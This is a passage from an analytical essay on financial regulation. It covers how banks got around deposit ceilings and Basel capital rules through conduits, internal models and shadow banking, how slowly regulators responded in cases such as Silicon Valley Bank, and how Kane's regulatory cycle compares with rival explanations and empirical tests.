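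He suspected that the rescue was generous partly because officials wanted to avoid blame. The officials in charge expected to leave office in January 2009, and a quick rescue won them praise from the industry while leaving much of the cost to others. The desire to avoid blame can therefore lead regulators to act quickly as well as to delay.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve had the legal authority and the information to press Silicon Valley Bank harder than it did. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The FDIC first estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion.

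Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the agency's review of the failure, published that April. He reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners had noted weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding about them until November 2022. They were planning to lower the bank's rating for that risk when it failed.

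Barr found that supervisory capacity was somewhat lacking. From 2016 to 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent. But he put more weight on a change in policy. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a conclusion. They kept collecting evidence when they already had enough to act.

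Barr had taken office in July 2022 and favoured stricter rules, so it suited him to blame his predecessors' policies. The dates of the warnings are better evidence than his account of the agency's culture. They show that supervisors had noticed the problem but were slow to enforce a remedy, so the bank had not needed a clever way round the rules.

People investigated all three cases because they ended in expensive failures. When a supervisor persuades a bank to sell its riskiest bonds in time, the public seldom hears about it. The cases can therefore show how regulators come to act late, but not how often they do.

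### Pay, staff and the revolving door

The thrift regulators certainly had trouble hiring good examiners. The FDIC gives these average salaries for 1984:

| Agency | Average examiner's salary |
|---|---|
| Federal Home Loan Bank Board | $24,775 |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | $30,764 |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | $32,505 |
| Federal Reserve | $37,900 |

The Federal Reserve paid examiners 53 percent more than the Board did, and thrifts regularly hired away the Board's experienced examiners for even higher pay. Better pay might not have prevented the collapse, since many banks with better-paid examiners also failed in the 1980s.

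An office move provides stronger evidence that staffing matters. In 1983 the regional Home Loan Bank that supervised thrifts in Texas and several nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff stayed behind. Kandrac and Schlusche, in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), found that the thrifts under this bank grew faster, took more risk and failed at greater cost than other thrifts, although the capital rules had not changed. In this case, the shortage of supervisors did harm that cannot easily be blamed on the attitude of the regulators in Washington.

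Kane's complaints about the revolving door, the movement of staff between agencies and the firms they regulate, have weaker support. He thought it made the SEC reluctant to act against the securities industry, an idea central to theories of capture. If officials went easy on firms in the hope of a job, one might expect them to leave for the industry mostly after periods of lenient enforcement. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. A likely reason is that banks pay more for people who understand the rules when breaking them is costly. That could give officials a reason to favour complicated rules, but not to ignore violations.

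deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, studied 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts. On the whole, the prospect of a private job seemed to make lawyers more aggressive, perhaps because they wanted to show off their skill. The results for lawyers based in Washington gave some support to the suspicion of favours. Neither study can rule out leniency that leaves no record, such as a decision not to open a case. But they make it hard to assume that banning later industry jobs would speed regulators up, and such a ban could make it harder to recruit the experts whom agencies already struggle to hire.

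### The case for delay

Regulators are slow partly because they must follow procedures that protect other people. Kane includes the duty to consult regulated firms, the burden of proof for punishing anyone, and the right to appeal in a country's regulatory culture. He traces the wish for such limits to past abuses of government power. The Federal Reserve acted faster than Congress when it redefined nonbank banks in 1983, but the Supreme Court later struck down the rule, so any firm that had changed its plans to comply had done so for an invalid rule.

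Regulators can also learn by waiting. Suppose a new financial product is equally likely to benefit society by $10 million a year or harm it by the same amount, and a year's use will reveal which. If the regulator bans the product at once, society gains nothing. If it waits a year, the expected result for that year is zero, and the regulator can then keep the product if it is good or ban it if it is bad. Having that choice is worth $5 million a year on average from then on, so the regulator should wait. But if a bad product would do $100 million of harm in the first year, waiting costs society $45 million on average that year, and the later gains take nine years to make that up.

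The thrift regulators had some reason to wait in 1982, since lower interest rates could have restored many firms. Of 237 thrifts that were insolvent by ordinary accounting standards that year, 68 were solvent again by 1987, some because they had raised new capital. Another 92 had merged or closed, and 77 were still open and insolvent. Waiting exposed the insurer to growing losses, so it was worthwhile only if regulators could tell which thrifts were recovering and close the others. The Board's generous accounting rules made the recovering thrifts harder to identify.

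## Bank capital rules and the growth of shadow banking

While American thrift regulators were loosening their capital rule in the 1980s, central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres were negotiating a common minimum capital requirement for commercial banks. They worked through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which has no power to make law, so each country has to write the committee's agreements into national rules. The committee has produced three rounds of rules, Basel I, II and III. Kane presented them in his 2011 slides as an example of his cycle. Banks began avoiding Basel I immediately and got better at it with practice, and the committee responded with Basel II and III "after a long delay".

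| Agreement | How it measures risk | How banks lowered the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Basel I (1988) | Fixed weights for broad classes of asset | Selling safe loans, moving assets into conduits |
| Basel II (in use from 2007) | Large banks' own models, or fixed weights | Low estimates of default |
| Basel III (agreed from 2010) | The same methods, with more capital and limits on the models | Selling the first losses to investors, lending to funds that lend |

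### Basel I and the safe loan

Basel I required a bank to hold capital equal to 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. It gave each class of assets a weight of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100 percent. A bank with $100 million of government bonds (weighted at 0), $100 million of home mortgages (50 percent) and $100 million of company loans (100 percent) had risk-weighted assets of $150 million, so it needed $12 million of capital.

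Every company loan had the same weight, whether the borrower was a large, stable manufacturer or a firm close to bankruptcy. A safe loan of $100 million and a risky one each needed $8 million of capital. With deposits costing 4 percent, the two might compare like this:

| | Safe company | Risky company |
|---|---|---|
| Capital required | $8 million | $8 million |
| Interest received in a year | $5.00 million | $8.00 million |
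| Average loss from default | $0.10 million | $1.50 million |
| Interest on $92 million of deposits | $3.68 million | $3.68 million |
| Average profit | $1.22 million | $2.82 million |
| Return on capital | 15% | 35% |

A bank with only $8 million of capital can hold one of these loans but not both. It does better by selling the safe loan to an insurer or a pension fund, which has no such requirement, and lending the money to the risky company. Its capital ratio stays at 8 percent, but its average losses rise fifteenfold. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) notes that critics soon attacked Basel I for encouraging this shift.

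A bank short of capital could use the same method to repair its ratio. A bank with $7 million of capital and $100 million of company loans has a ratio of 7 percent, below the 8 percent minimum. If it sells its safest $12.5 million of loans and repays depositors with the money, its loans fall to $87.5 million and its ratio rises to 8 percent. Kane thought managers found it temptingly easy to do this and to adjust the reserves they set aside for bad loans. The sale removes some risk from the bank, but less than selling its worst loans would, even though the ratio improves by the same amount.

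### Securitisation

Banks could sell loans in bulk through securitisation. A bank sells a pool of loans to a separate company created for the purpose, which pays for them by selling securities to investors. The investors receive the borrowers' payments.

The company usually divides the securities into slices, called tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. In a $100 million pool, a junior tranche might take the first $5 million of losses, a middle tranche the next $15 million, and a senior tranche the rest. If the pool loses $8 million, the junior investors lose everything, the middle ones lose $3 million and the senior ones lose nothing. The senior tranche can therefore be a safe investment even when many of the loans are risky.

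In *Innovation-Framing Regulation*, Ford (2013) writes that securitisation made credit easier to get for individuals and small businesses. It also gave lenders less reason to be careful, because a lender that expects to sell a loan does not expect to lose money if the borrower defaults. Basel I lowered a bank's capital requirement when it securitised loans, which made sense as long as the buyers actually took on the risk.

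### Conduits

In the years before the 2007 crisis, banks used conduits to get the lower capital requirement while keeping the risk. Conduits were companies that did little except borrow money to buy and hold loans and securities. A conduit typically bought assets that matured in three to five years. It paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that usually fell due within 30 days, so it had to keep selling new paper to repay the old.

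This is a bank's business without the deposits, the insurance or the capital requirement, and it is part of what economists call shadow banking. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) reports that American investors held $1.3 trillion of asset-backed commercial paper in July 2007, compared with $940 billion of Treasury bills outstanding. Most of the buyers were money-market funds, which had drawn savers away from banks in the 1970s.

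The funds wanted very safe investments, so the bank behind a conduit promised to buy the paper if nobody else would. The amount of capital regulators required for this promise depended on its form. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to pay even if the conduit's assets defaulted, and regulators required as much capital as if the bank held the assets itself. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to pay only if the assets were not in default. Regulators required little or no capital for this form because they reasoned that it covered a temporary shortage of buyers, not bad loans.

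For $100 million of company loans, the requirements were:

| How the bank is exposed to the loans | Capital required |
|---|---|
| It holds them directly | $8 million |
| It gives a conduit a credit guarantee | $8 million |
| It gives a liquidity guarantee, US rules before July 2004 | Nothing |
| It gives a liquidity guarantee, US rules from July 2004 | $0.8 million |
| It gives a liquidity guarantee, Basel II's fixed-weight method | $1.6 million |

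The two guarantees protected investors equally well in practice, because banks chose the definition of default. A contract might count the assets as in default only after a credit-rating firm had downgraded them below investment grade, or after late payments had passed some threshold. Both happen slowly. If a conduit's mortgages begin to go bad in August but don't pass the threshold until November, an investor holding 30-day paper collects from the bank in September, and the bank is left with the mortgages.

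Acharya and colleagues also estimated whether conduits would have been profitable without the lower capital requirement. They assumed that shareholders' money costs a bank five percentage points a year more than short-term debt, so avoiding $8 million of capital on $100 million of loans saves $400,000 a year. Few banks disclosed their income from conduits, and the estimate relies on two that earned about $100,000 a year per $100 million of loans. With full capital, they would have lost $300,000 a year. This calculation applies Kane's condition for avoidance to actual figures.

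### The exemption of 2004

American regulators had a chance to close this gap before the crisis. The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, had hidden debts in companies that resembled conduits, and the board that sets American accounting standards began to review its rules for such companies. The market for conduit paper stopped growing. In 2003 the board issued new standards that would have made banks put most conduits back on their balance sheets.

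Banks avoided the accounting change cheaply. The new standards did not apply if someone outside the bank bore most of a conduit's expected loss, meaning its average loss. The assets had rarely defaulted, so this average was small, about 0.1 percent of assets by one industry estimate. For a conduit with $1 billion of assets, the bank could sell an investor a note that absorbed the first $1 million of losses. If the conduit lost $50 million, the bank would have to cover the other $49 million. Citigroup restructured two conduits with $93 billion of commercial paper and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

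In July 2004 the four federal banking agencies let banks exclude conduit assets from their risk-weighted assets, even when accounting rules put those assets on the balance sheet. The agencies also set the capital requirement for liquidity guarantees at a tenth of the usual level. Asset-backed commercial paper with such guarantees from commercial banks then grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007.

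The agencies knew about conduits and had the authority to act, but they used it to make the favourable treatment permanent, so regulatory lag does not describe this episode well. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for assets on a bank's own balance sheet, and their banks did not sponsor conduits. Two countries are a small comparison, but they show that a regulator could stop this form of avoidance with a simple rule.

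Differences among individual banks also suggest that they used conduits to reduce the capital they had to hold. Acharya and colleagues studied 126 American and European banks with more than $50 billion of assets between 2000 and 2006. Banks with less equity relative to total assets sponsored more conduits with liquidity guarantees, but not more with credit guarantees. Credit guarantees exposed banks to nearly the same risk but did not reduce required capital. If banks had wanted conduits mainly as an investment, the type of guarantee should not have made this difference.

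### Who bore the losses

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, saying it could no longer value them. Investors in conduit paper became nervous and stopped buying, in what was effectively a bank run. Within a day, the extra interest that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. By December, the amount of conduit paper outstanding had fallen from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion.

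Investors recovered their money in full on 97.5 percent of the commercial paper outstanding in July 2007, and no conduit with a credit or liquidity guarantee had defaulted by the end of 2008. Nobody published the losses on the underlying assets, so Acharya and colleagues assumed losses of 5 to 15 percent. They estimated that the firms behind the conduits lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, while outside investors lost between about $2 billion and $5 billion.

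Some banks had promised to support conduit paper worth more than their own capital. At the start of 2007, Citigroup's conduits had issued $92.7 billion of paper, and its main regulatory capital was $90.9 billion. The Dutch bank ABN Amro had $68.6 billion of paper and $31.2 billion of capital, so a 15 percent loss on its conduits would have consumed about a third of that capital. In the three days around August 9, the share price of a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity fell by about 1.1 percentage points more than that of a similar bank without conduits.

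The banks behind conduits kept nearly all the risk and still bought assets that did badly. The capital rule had let them take that risk while holding almost no capital against it. Their losses complicate the common explanation that lenders were careless because they passed the risk to somebody else. Ford's account of mortgage lending relies on that explanation, which may well be right about mortgages.

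The name "shadow banking" also seems slightly misleading for conduits, because it implies a separate industry that competes with banks, and commercial banks sponsored about three quarters of conduit paper. In a later draft of his paper on shadowy banking, Kane pointed out that much of the business took place inside banking groups, often in affiliates that were not banks. He preferred to call it safety-net arbitrage. In his view, investors accepted such paper because they expected governments to rescue the large banks behind it, and taxpayers received nothing for bearing that risk.

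### Basel II and the banks' own models

The committee knew that Basel I treated safe and risky loans alike, and it wrote Basel II to fix this. A bank could keep using fixed weights, under the standardized approach, or apply to use its own models. A bank using a model estimated the chance that each borrower would default within a year, and a formula turned the estimate into a risk weight. A loan to a strong company then needed less capital than a loan to a weak one, so the bank no longer gained by selling the safe loan.

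Under Basel I, a bank had to change what it owned to reduce its required capital, but the new method in Basel II let it change its risk estimates instead. Supervisors had to approve every model, and a bank had to show that it had already used the model for at least three years. But many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters in total, and supervisors could not easily tell when an assumption was too optimistic.

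Behn and colleagues checked the estimates using the German central bank's register of large loans. Of the 1,603 German banks in their sample, 45 applied to use models. These were the largest banks and made about half of the loans. Each model needed approval, so they moved to the new system one portfolio at a time, and in the meantime they reported default estimates for all their loans. For several years, the estimates determined a bank's capital requirement for only some of its loans.

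The researchers could then compare two banks' estimates, made in the same year, of the chance that the same company would default. These estimates should have been similar, but they were 22 to 29 percent lower where they affected the bank's capital requirement. For a typical borrower, this reduced the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

The estimates were also too low compared with what happened. An earlier draft, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), gives the yearly figures for 2008 to 2012:

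| | Loans where the model set the capital | Loans still under fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, by year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.9% | 7.7% |

Banks called the first group safer, but it defaulted more often. The 2021 version of the study estimates that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the first group by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

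The estimates remained too low through the recovery from Germany's 2009 recession, until the data ended in 2012, so the recession is unlikely to fully explain the error. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they had reported as safer, which suggests that somebody in the bank knew they were riskier. The underestimation was greatest where a low estimate saved the most capital, as at banks that had little to spare.

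Even so, the study does not show that bankers falsified numbers, and Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about fraud. Banks did not lower their default estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system. But in 2010, estimates fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. One possible reason is that loan officers stopped recording doubts based on information the model lacked, such as a poor impression of a company's managers, because recording them would have raised the bank's capital requirement. A model built on older loans would then predict defaults less accurately for new ones, even though nobody had altered it.

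Part of the reduction in capital was deliberate. The committee set the formula so that requirements would be slightly lower on average than under fixed weights, to reward banks for the expense of building models. The 45 banks increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to the others, so a rule meant to make banks safer also helped the largest ones grow. Some of this lending may have been useful, but the study does not weigh that benefit against the reduction in capital.

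Ford argues that Basel II failed because it relied on banks as partners and so encouraged gamesmanship. The German evidence supports this. But Basel II cannot explain much of the American crisis, because American commercial banks were still under Basel I in 2007 and used conduits to exploit a weakness in it.

Regulators also opened a gap in Basel II that benefited the governments they worked for. The agreement tied the risk weight for government debt to credit ratings but let national authorities choose a lower weight for debt in their own currency. Kane noted that the European Union used this clause to set the weight at zero. A bank could then lend to a heavily indebted member state without holding any capital against the risk of default, which became a serious problem in 2010.

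### Basel III

The committee responded to the crisis with Basel III and agreed the first part in 2010. The new rules require banks to have common equity (ordinary shareholders' money) equal to 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. The old rules required only about 2 percent in common equity and accepted weaker kinds of capital for the rest. A buffer adds another 2.5 percent, and a bank that dips into it has to restrict dividends and bonuses. Basel III also added a leverage ratio.

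The second part, which the committee agreed in 2017, stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of what the fixed weights would give. If the fixed weights require $8 billion of capital, for example, the bank needs at least $5.8 billion, whatever its models predict. This limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate, though it does not make the models more accurate.

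The United States has been slow to adopt the second part. Its regulators proposed a version in July 2023 that would have raised large banks' requirements by about 16 percent. Banks campaigned hard against it, arguing that it would make loans more expensive. In September 2024 Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve outlined a milder version that would raise the largest banks' requirements by about 9 percent. Regulators had adopted neither version by the end of 2025. American law already limits the use of models in another way. The largest banks must also calculate their requirement with fixed weights and meet the stricter of the two results.

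### Private credit and synthetic risk transfers

Higher capital requirements for banks make lending outside the banking system more attractive. Private credit funds, for example, lend directly to companies, using money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals. These investors usually cannot withdraw their money at short notice, so the funds are less exposed to runs than conduits were.

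But the funds often borrow from banks too, and a bank may need much less capital to lend to a fund than to lend to the fund's customers. If a bank lends a company $100 million, it needs $8 million of capital under the basic 8 percent rule. A fund could instead make the same loan with $35 million from its investors and $65 million borrowed from the bank. If the rules treat the bank's loan to the fund as the senior tranche of a securitisation, its risk weight can be as low as 20 percent, and the bank then needs only about $1 million of capital.

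The bank's risk has also fallen, because the fund's investors lose $35 million before the bank loses anything. Whether $1 million is enough depends mainly on how many such loans go bad together. The senior tranches of 2007 also looked well protected against any one borrower's default.

In a synthetic risk transfer, the bank keeps the loans but pays investors to take the first losses on them. Suppose investors put up $12.5 million in cash to cover the first losses on $100 million of company loans. The bank keeps the risk on the remaining $87.5 million, which can also qualify for a risk weight of 20 percent, and its capital requirement drops from $8 million to $1.4 million. If the bank pays the investors $1 million a year, the deal is worthwhile when the $6.6 million of freed capital can earn more than about 15 percent elsewhere. That threshold is somewhat lower once the bank counts the losses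 the investors absorb.

This differs from a conduit because the investors have paid in advance and lose their money if the loans go bad. It is hard to say that such a deal defeats the purpose of a capital rule, because $12.5 million of outside money can now absorb losses, and the rule required only $8 million. However, that money covers only these loans and only until the contract ends, whereas a bank's own capital covers any loss at any time. If the investors borrowed their $12.5 million from another bank, some of the risk has returned to the banking system.

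Non-bank financial firms held more than $250 trillion at the end of 2024, about half of the world's financial assets, according to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. This total is a poor measure of avoidance of capital rules, because it includes pension funds, insurers and share funds that would exist whatever the rules were. Bank lending to non-bank financial firms is a more direct sign of the connection between the two sectors, and in the United States it exceeded $1 trillion in 2025. Regulation accounts for only some of the growth in non-bank finance, and economists disagree about how much.

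### Did avoidance undo the accords?

In his 2012 paper, Kane called the hope that capital rules would prevent crises overly optimistic and unsupported by research. He cited a study which found that risk-weighted capital did not help predict which banks would need a rescue. He also noted that most banks reported far more capital than Basel required, even during the crisis, and took this as a sign that the minimum had never been very burdensome.

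That last observation is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument, since banks have little reason to avoid a rule that doesn't constrain them. The ratios were probably high partly because banks had already avoided the rule. In the banks that Acharya and colleagues studied, total assets rose from 1.8 times risk-weighted assets in 2000 to 2.2 times in 2006. If a bank's official ratio had stayed at 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, its capital would have fallen from $4.40 to $3.60 for every $100 of total assets.

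The reply to Kane is that banks now have much more capital. The same sample had an average capital ratio of 8.4 percent before the crisis. The 22 large American banks in the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test started at 13.4 percent, under a stricter definition of capital. In the test's imaginary recession, their ratio fell to 11.6 percent, still far above the minimum. The two groups contain different banks, but that alone can't explain such a large increase.

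To cancel this increase through gaming, banks today would have to understate their risk-weighted assets by about 37 percent more than they did before 2008. The German study shows that such an understatement is possible, because a 76 percent shortfall in capital means that the reported risk was about 43 percent too low. But the study covers corporate loans under Basel II's models, and large American banks must also satisfy the fixed weights. Avoidance has therefore probably not offset all of the extra capital, although some of that capital may be less protective than it looks.

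Kane's criticism of the risk weights has held up better. He complained that they took little account of interest-rate risk, and a long-term government bond still has a weight of zero no matter how far its price would fall if rates rose. The risk-weighted ratio therefore did not measure the interest-rate risk that ruined Silicon Valley Bank.

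## Rival explanations and the evidence for the cycle

Kane's account fits the history of deposit ceilings, nonbank banks and capital rules, but several other explanations fit much of the same history. Choosing between them requires looking for events where their predictions differ.

### Capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit, an idea that became known as capture. If he was right, a banking rule should last as long as it helps bankers, and bankers should be its main defenders. Kane, by contrast, expected firms to attack a rule that burdened them.

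Regulatory capture explains the support for ceilings on deposit interest rates well. Bankers favoured the ceilings for at least thirty years while economists criticised them. Some bankers stopped supporting them in the late 1950s and early 1960s, mainly because competing thrifts had no ceiling. But capture does not explain why banks offered free bookkeeping and invented new certificates to get round a rule they wanted to keep. Kane's account does, because a bank gains most when it avoids the ceiling and its rivals obey it.

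The two accounts also explain slow regulators differently. Edward Kane attributed much of the delay to poor adaptation, whereas a captured regulator does not want to respond. In *Loopholes And Financial Innovation*, Cohen and Stephen Kane claim that supervisors deliberately left open the loopholes in the ban on checking interest because they needed institutions to regulate, but the paper gives no direct evidence of that motive. The Federal Reserve's handling of the savings ceilings in the late 1960s suggests the opposite, since it closed off one source of funds after another.

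Capture theory is worst at explaining rules that an industry opposed but failed to stop. Large American banks, for example, must now hold far more capital than before 2008, and a regulator working for them would hardly have required this.

### Crises and fading memories

The law professor John Coffee explains those capital rules with a "regulatory sine curve", in which oversight tightens after a crash, when public anger overcomes the industry's resistance, and loosens as memories fade. Kaal, in *Dynamic Regulation of the Financial Services Industry*, cites Coffee and the historian Stuart Banner, who studied 300 years of securities regulation and concluded that crashes, rather than new technology, bring new rules. Kaal adds that the United States has had more than a dozen banking crises since 1792 and that new regulation followed most of them. In 2002 and 2010, Congress also overhauled the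 rules on how companies govern themselves, after doing comparatively little for more than seventy years.

Coffee and Kane disagree about how rules weaken. Coffee argues that officials relax them in good times, so firms don't need loopholes. Kane argues that the rules stay the same while firms find ways around them. Nonbank banks fit Kane's account, because firms rushed to form them in the 1980s under a law that had not changed since 1970. The 2004 exemption for conduits, which regulators granted during a boom, fits Coffee's account, as does the lenient supervision of Silicon Valley Bank.

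Kane and Coffee also disagree about what prompts the next rule. As Kane would expect, Congress extended the Bank Holding Company Act in 1970 without a preceding wave of bank failures. But the 1987 law that stopped the spread of nonbank banks was mainly a rescue of the thrifts' insurance fund. Avoidance explains that law's provisions on nonbank banks, while the thrift crisis helps explain its timing. In slides from 2011, Kane conceded that re-regulation often follows a crisis, which makes his account harder to distinguish from Coffee's.

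### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodhart was writing about the money supply. It had moved fairly closely with national income for years, so central banks tried to steer the economy by controlling it. Banks and their customers then made more use of close substitutes for money that the official figures left out, and the figures became a poorer guide to income.

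The Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* links this problem to avoidance, arguing that firms innovate when doing so costs less than complying, which is close to Kane's condition. The paper reports an impression that innovation had been slower in Germany and Switzerland, where financial regulation had changed less, and that the demand for money had been steadier there. It calls this a conjecture and says that a proper test would need measures of both innovation and regulatory change.

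Goodhart's law applies to fewer cases than the dialectic. A ban on opening branches doesn't rely on a statistic, so the law doesn't apply to it. The law also doesn't predict that a regulator will respond when a measure fails. It does make one sharper prediction, which is that a measure should lose accuracy where officials rely on it and stay accurate elsewhere. The German banks' default estimates fit this prediction because they were too low only where they set the capital requirement. Goodhart's law therefore describes one way that firms avoid rules, and it can be true whether or not the rest of Kane's cycle is.

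### Technology and demand

Regulation had little to do with the creation of many financial products. Mishkin (1990), in *Financial Innovation and Current Trends in U.S. Financial Markets*, traces several of them to unstable interest rates. The rate on three-month Treasury bills stayed between 1 and 3.5 percent in the 1950s but ranged from 5 to over 15 percent in the 1980s. Lenders wanted protection from such swings. In 1975, California savings-and-loan associations began to offer adjustable-rate mortgages, and the Chicago Board of Trade opened a market in financial futures, contracts to trade a security later at a price agreed today. Interest-rate swaps, in which two institutions exchange fixed payments for variable ones, followed in 1981. Mishkin also expected regulation to drive innovation when firms could make large profits by avoiding a burdensome rule.

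If technology and demand explain a product, it should appear even where there is no rule to avoid, and where there is such a rule, the product should survive its repeal. The evidence from money-market funds is mixed, because they shrank once banks could compete with them but did not disappear.

By 1991 Kane himself was writing that technological change, "not regulatory change", had been the primary force breaking down the divisions between types of financial firm and between national markets. He described deregulation as a two-stage process. Firms first entered each other's markets through substitute products, new legal forms and offshore offices. Regulators at first tried to defend their own firms' market share, and later changed the law to formally allow what they had failed to stop.

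This is compatible with the dialectic, because better technology makes avoidance cheaper. But it makes it harder to tell how much of a change regulation caused. Suppose a money-market fund grows to $100 million because deposit rates have a ceiling and computers are cheap, and it would have stayed at zero if either cause had been missing. Then each cause accounts for all of the growth. Dividing the credit makes sense only when the causes work more or less separately.

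### Statistical tests

Economists long had more theories of financial innovation than tests of them. Scott Frame and Lawrence White reviewed the research in 2004 and found few empirical studies. Economists have since done many more, helped by detailed records of individual loans.

Baer (1988) ran an early test that could have failed in two ways. In the Chicago Fed's *Regulatory Burden Handicaps Low-Risk Banking*, he asked why large manufacturers were borrowing less from banks and more by selling commercial paper. He estimated a "regulatory tax", the extra cost that reserve and capital requirements add to a bank loan. Suppose Kodak can borrow $20 million from investors at 8 percent. To lend Kodak the same amount, a bank must raise about $20.6 million in deposits, because it must leave 3 percent of them at the Federal Reserve without interest. To pay its depositors 8 percent, it must charge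 Kodak about 8.25 percent.

If this tax was driving borrowers away, banks should have gained business when it fell and lost business when it rose. The tax fell from 1977 until the early 1980s as reserve requirements became lighter, then rose as regulators demanded more capital. Banks' share of large manufacturers' total debt rose from 1977 to 1981 and fell afterwards, apart from a sharp jump in 1984.

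This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only one rise and one fall in about ten years. According to one passage in the article, the tax fell until 1982, a year after the banks' share had peaked. Banks' share of short-term debt, where commercial paper competes most directly with bank loans, also fits the theory poorly. It fell from 48 percent in 1975 to 27 percent in 1986, and much of that decline came while the tax was falling. Something else, perhaps cheaper technology, must have been drawing these borrowers away too. *Does regulation drive innovations?* (1988), a second article from the same bank, notes that people who wanted wider powers for banks usually started from the view that market innovations had caused the banks' decline.

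The best-known attempt to divide the credit concerns American home loans. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, studied lenders that take no deposits, whose share of new mortgages rose from roughly 30 percent in 2007 to 50 percent in 2015. They first compared counties. Suppose that in one county the banks had to add a lot of capital, and the non-bank share rose from 30 to 55 percent. In another, the banks had to add little, and the share rose from 30 to 45 percent. The extra ten points in the first county are then a sign of the rule's effect, since a nationwide change in technology would have reached both. (These figures are invented.)

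The researchers did this for capital requirements and three other burdens: stricter treatment of the right to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over earlier lending, and the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which moved the firms it supervised to less lenient regulators. In each case, banks lent less where the burden was heavier, and non-banks made up part of the difference.

They then built a model of the mortgage market and asked how far non-banks would have grown if some conditions had stayed as they were in 2008:

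| What changes in the model after 2008 | Growth in the non-bank share |
|---|---|
| Neither regulation nor online lending technology | About 0 points |
| Regulation only | About 12 points |
| Technology only | About 6 points |
| Both, as actually happened | About 20 points |

Regulation therefore accounts for about 60 percent of the growth and technology for about 30 percent. Buchak and colleagues put the shares at 55 and 35 percent in an earlier version of the paper, so the exact split depends on modelling choices. The two effects add up to 18 of the 20 points, so little of the growth is left to be explained by the two causes acting together. A large joint effect would make such percentages meaningless.

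The 60 percent estimate is less certain than the county comparisons because the model infers the regulatory burden largely by elimination. Banks' funding costs and interest rates had hardly changed relative to those of non-banks, so the researchers attributed the banks' retreat to regulation. Anything else that made banks reluctant to lend after 2010 would also be counted as regulation. Prices are also evidence against a simple account in which escaping the rules made loans cheaper. Non-banks without online platforms charged only about 0.03 percentage points less than banks, while online lenders charged 0.13 points more, apparently because borrowers would pay for convenience.

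Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, found a similar effect in loans to companies. They used a confidential register of syndicated loans (large loans that several lenders share) from 1993 to 2014 to compare banks that held parts of the same loan in the same year. Because the borrower was the same, worries about that borrower were unlikely to explain why some banks sold their part and others didn't. Banks with less capital sold more, especially when capital was scarce. When the banks in a loan had capital one standard deviation lower (a typical amount of variation), the non-bank share of the loan was 3.25 percentage points higher, compared with an average share of about 23 percent.

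Banks that are short of capital might differ from other banks in other ways, so the researchers also used the American version of Basel III. Some of its provisions were unexpected and left certain banks short of capital for reasons unrelated to their company loans. Those banks also sold loans to non-banks.

Both studies show that business moves away from banks when a rule makes it more expensive for them, but neither shows that banks found a way around the rule. Many of the mortgage lenders were independent companies that the bank rules had never covered. The company loans went to unaffiliated buyers, so the selling banks shed the risk, as regulators intended. The concern with those sales is their effect on the wider financial system, because in the 2008 crisis, loans with more non-bank funding had larger cuts in credit and larger falls in price.

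Growth in non-bank lending is not a reliable sign of stricter rules. Neuhann and Saidi, cited by Irani and colleagues, argue that loosening the limits on banks' activities also helped non-banks expand in syndicated lending.

These tests also cover only the first half of the cycle, in which firms and customers respond to a rule, and not the regulator's response to them.

### Can the theory fail?

Critics can object that no history could count against Kane's theory. He did not say how long the cycle takes, so if firms have not avoided a rule after twenty years, his defenders can say that the avoidance lag is still running. If the regulator then tightens, extends or drops the rule, they can count that as the next move in the cycle. In 1991 Kane classed deregulation as a special case of re-regulation. If the regulator does nothing, they can say that the regulatory lag is still running.

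This objection succeeds against the cycle as a whole. What can fail are the claims from which Kane built it:

- Avoidance should shrink when a rule becomes cheaper to obey. Savers did leave money-market funds when banks could pay market rates.
- Firms that a rule constrains most should avoid it most, and in the form it exempts. Banks with little capital did sponsor more conduits, but only with the type of guarantee that saved capital.
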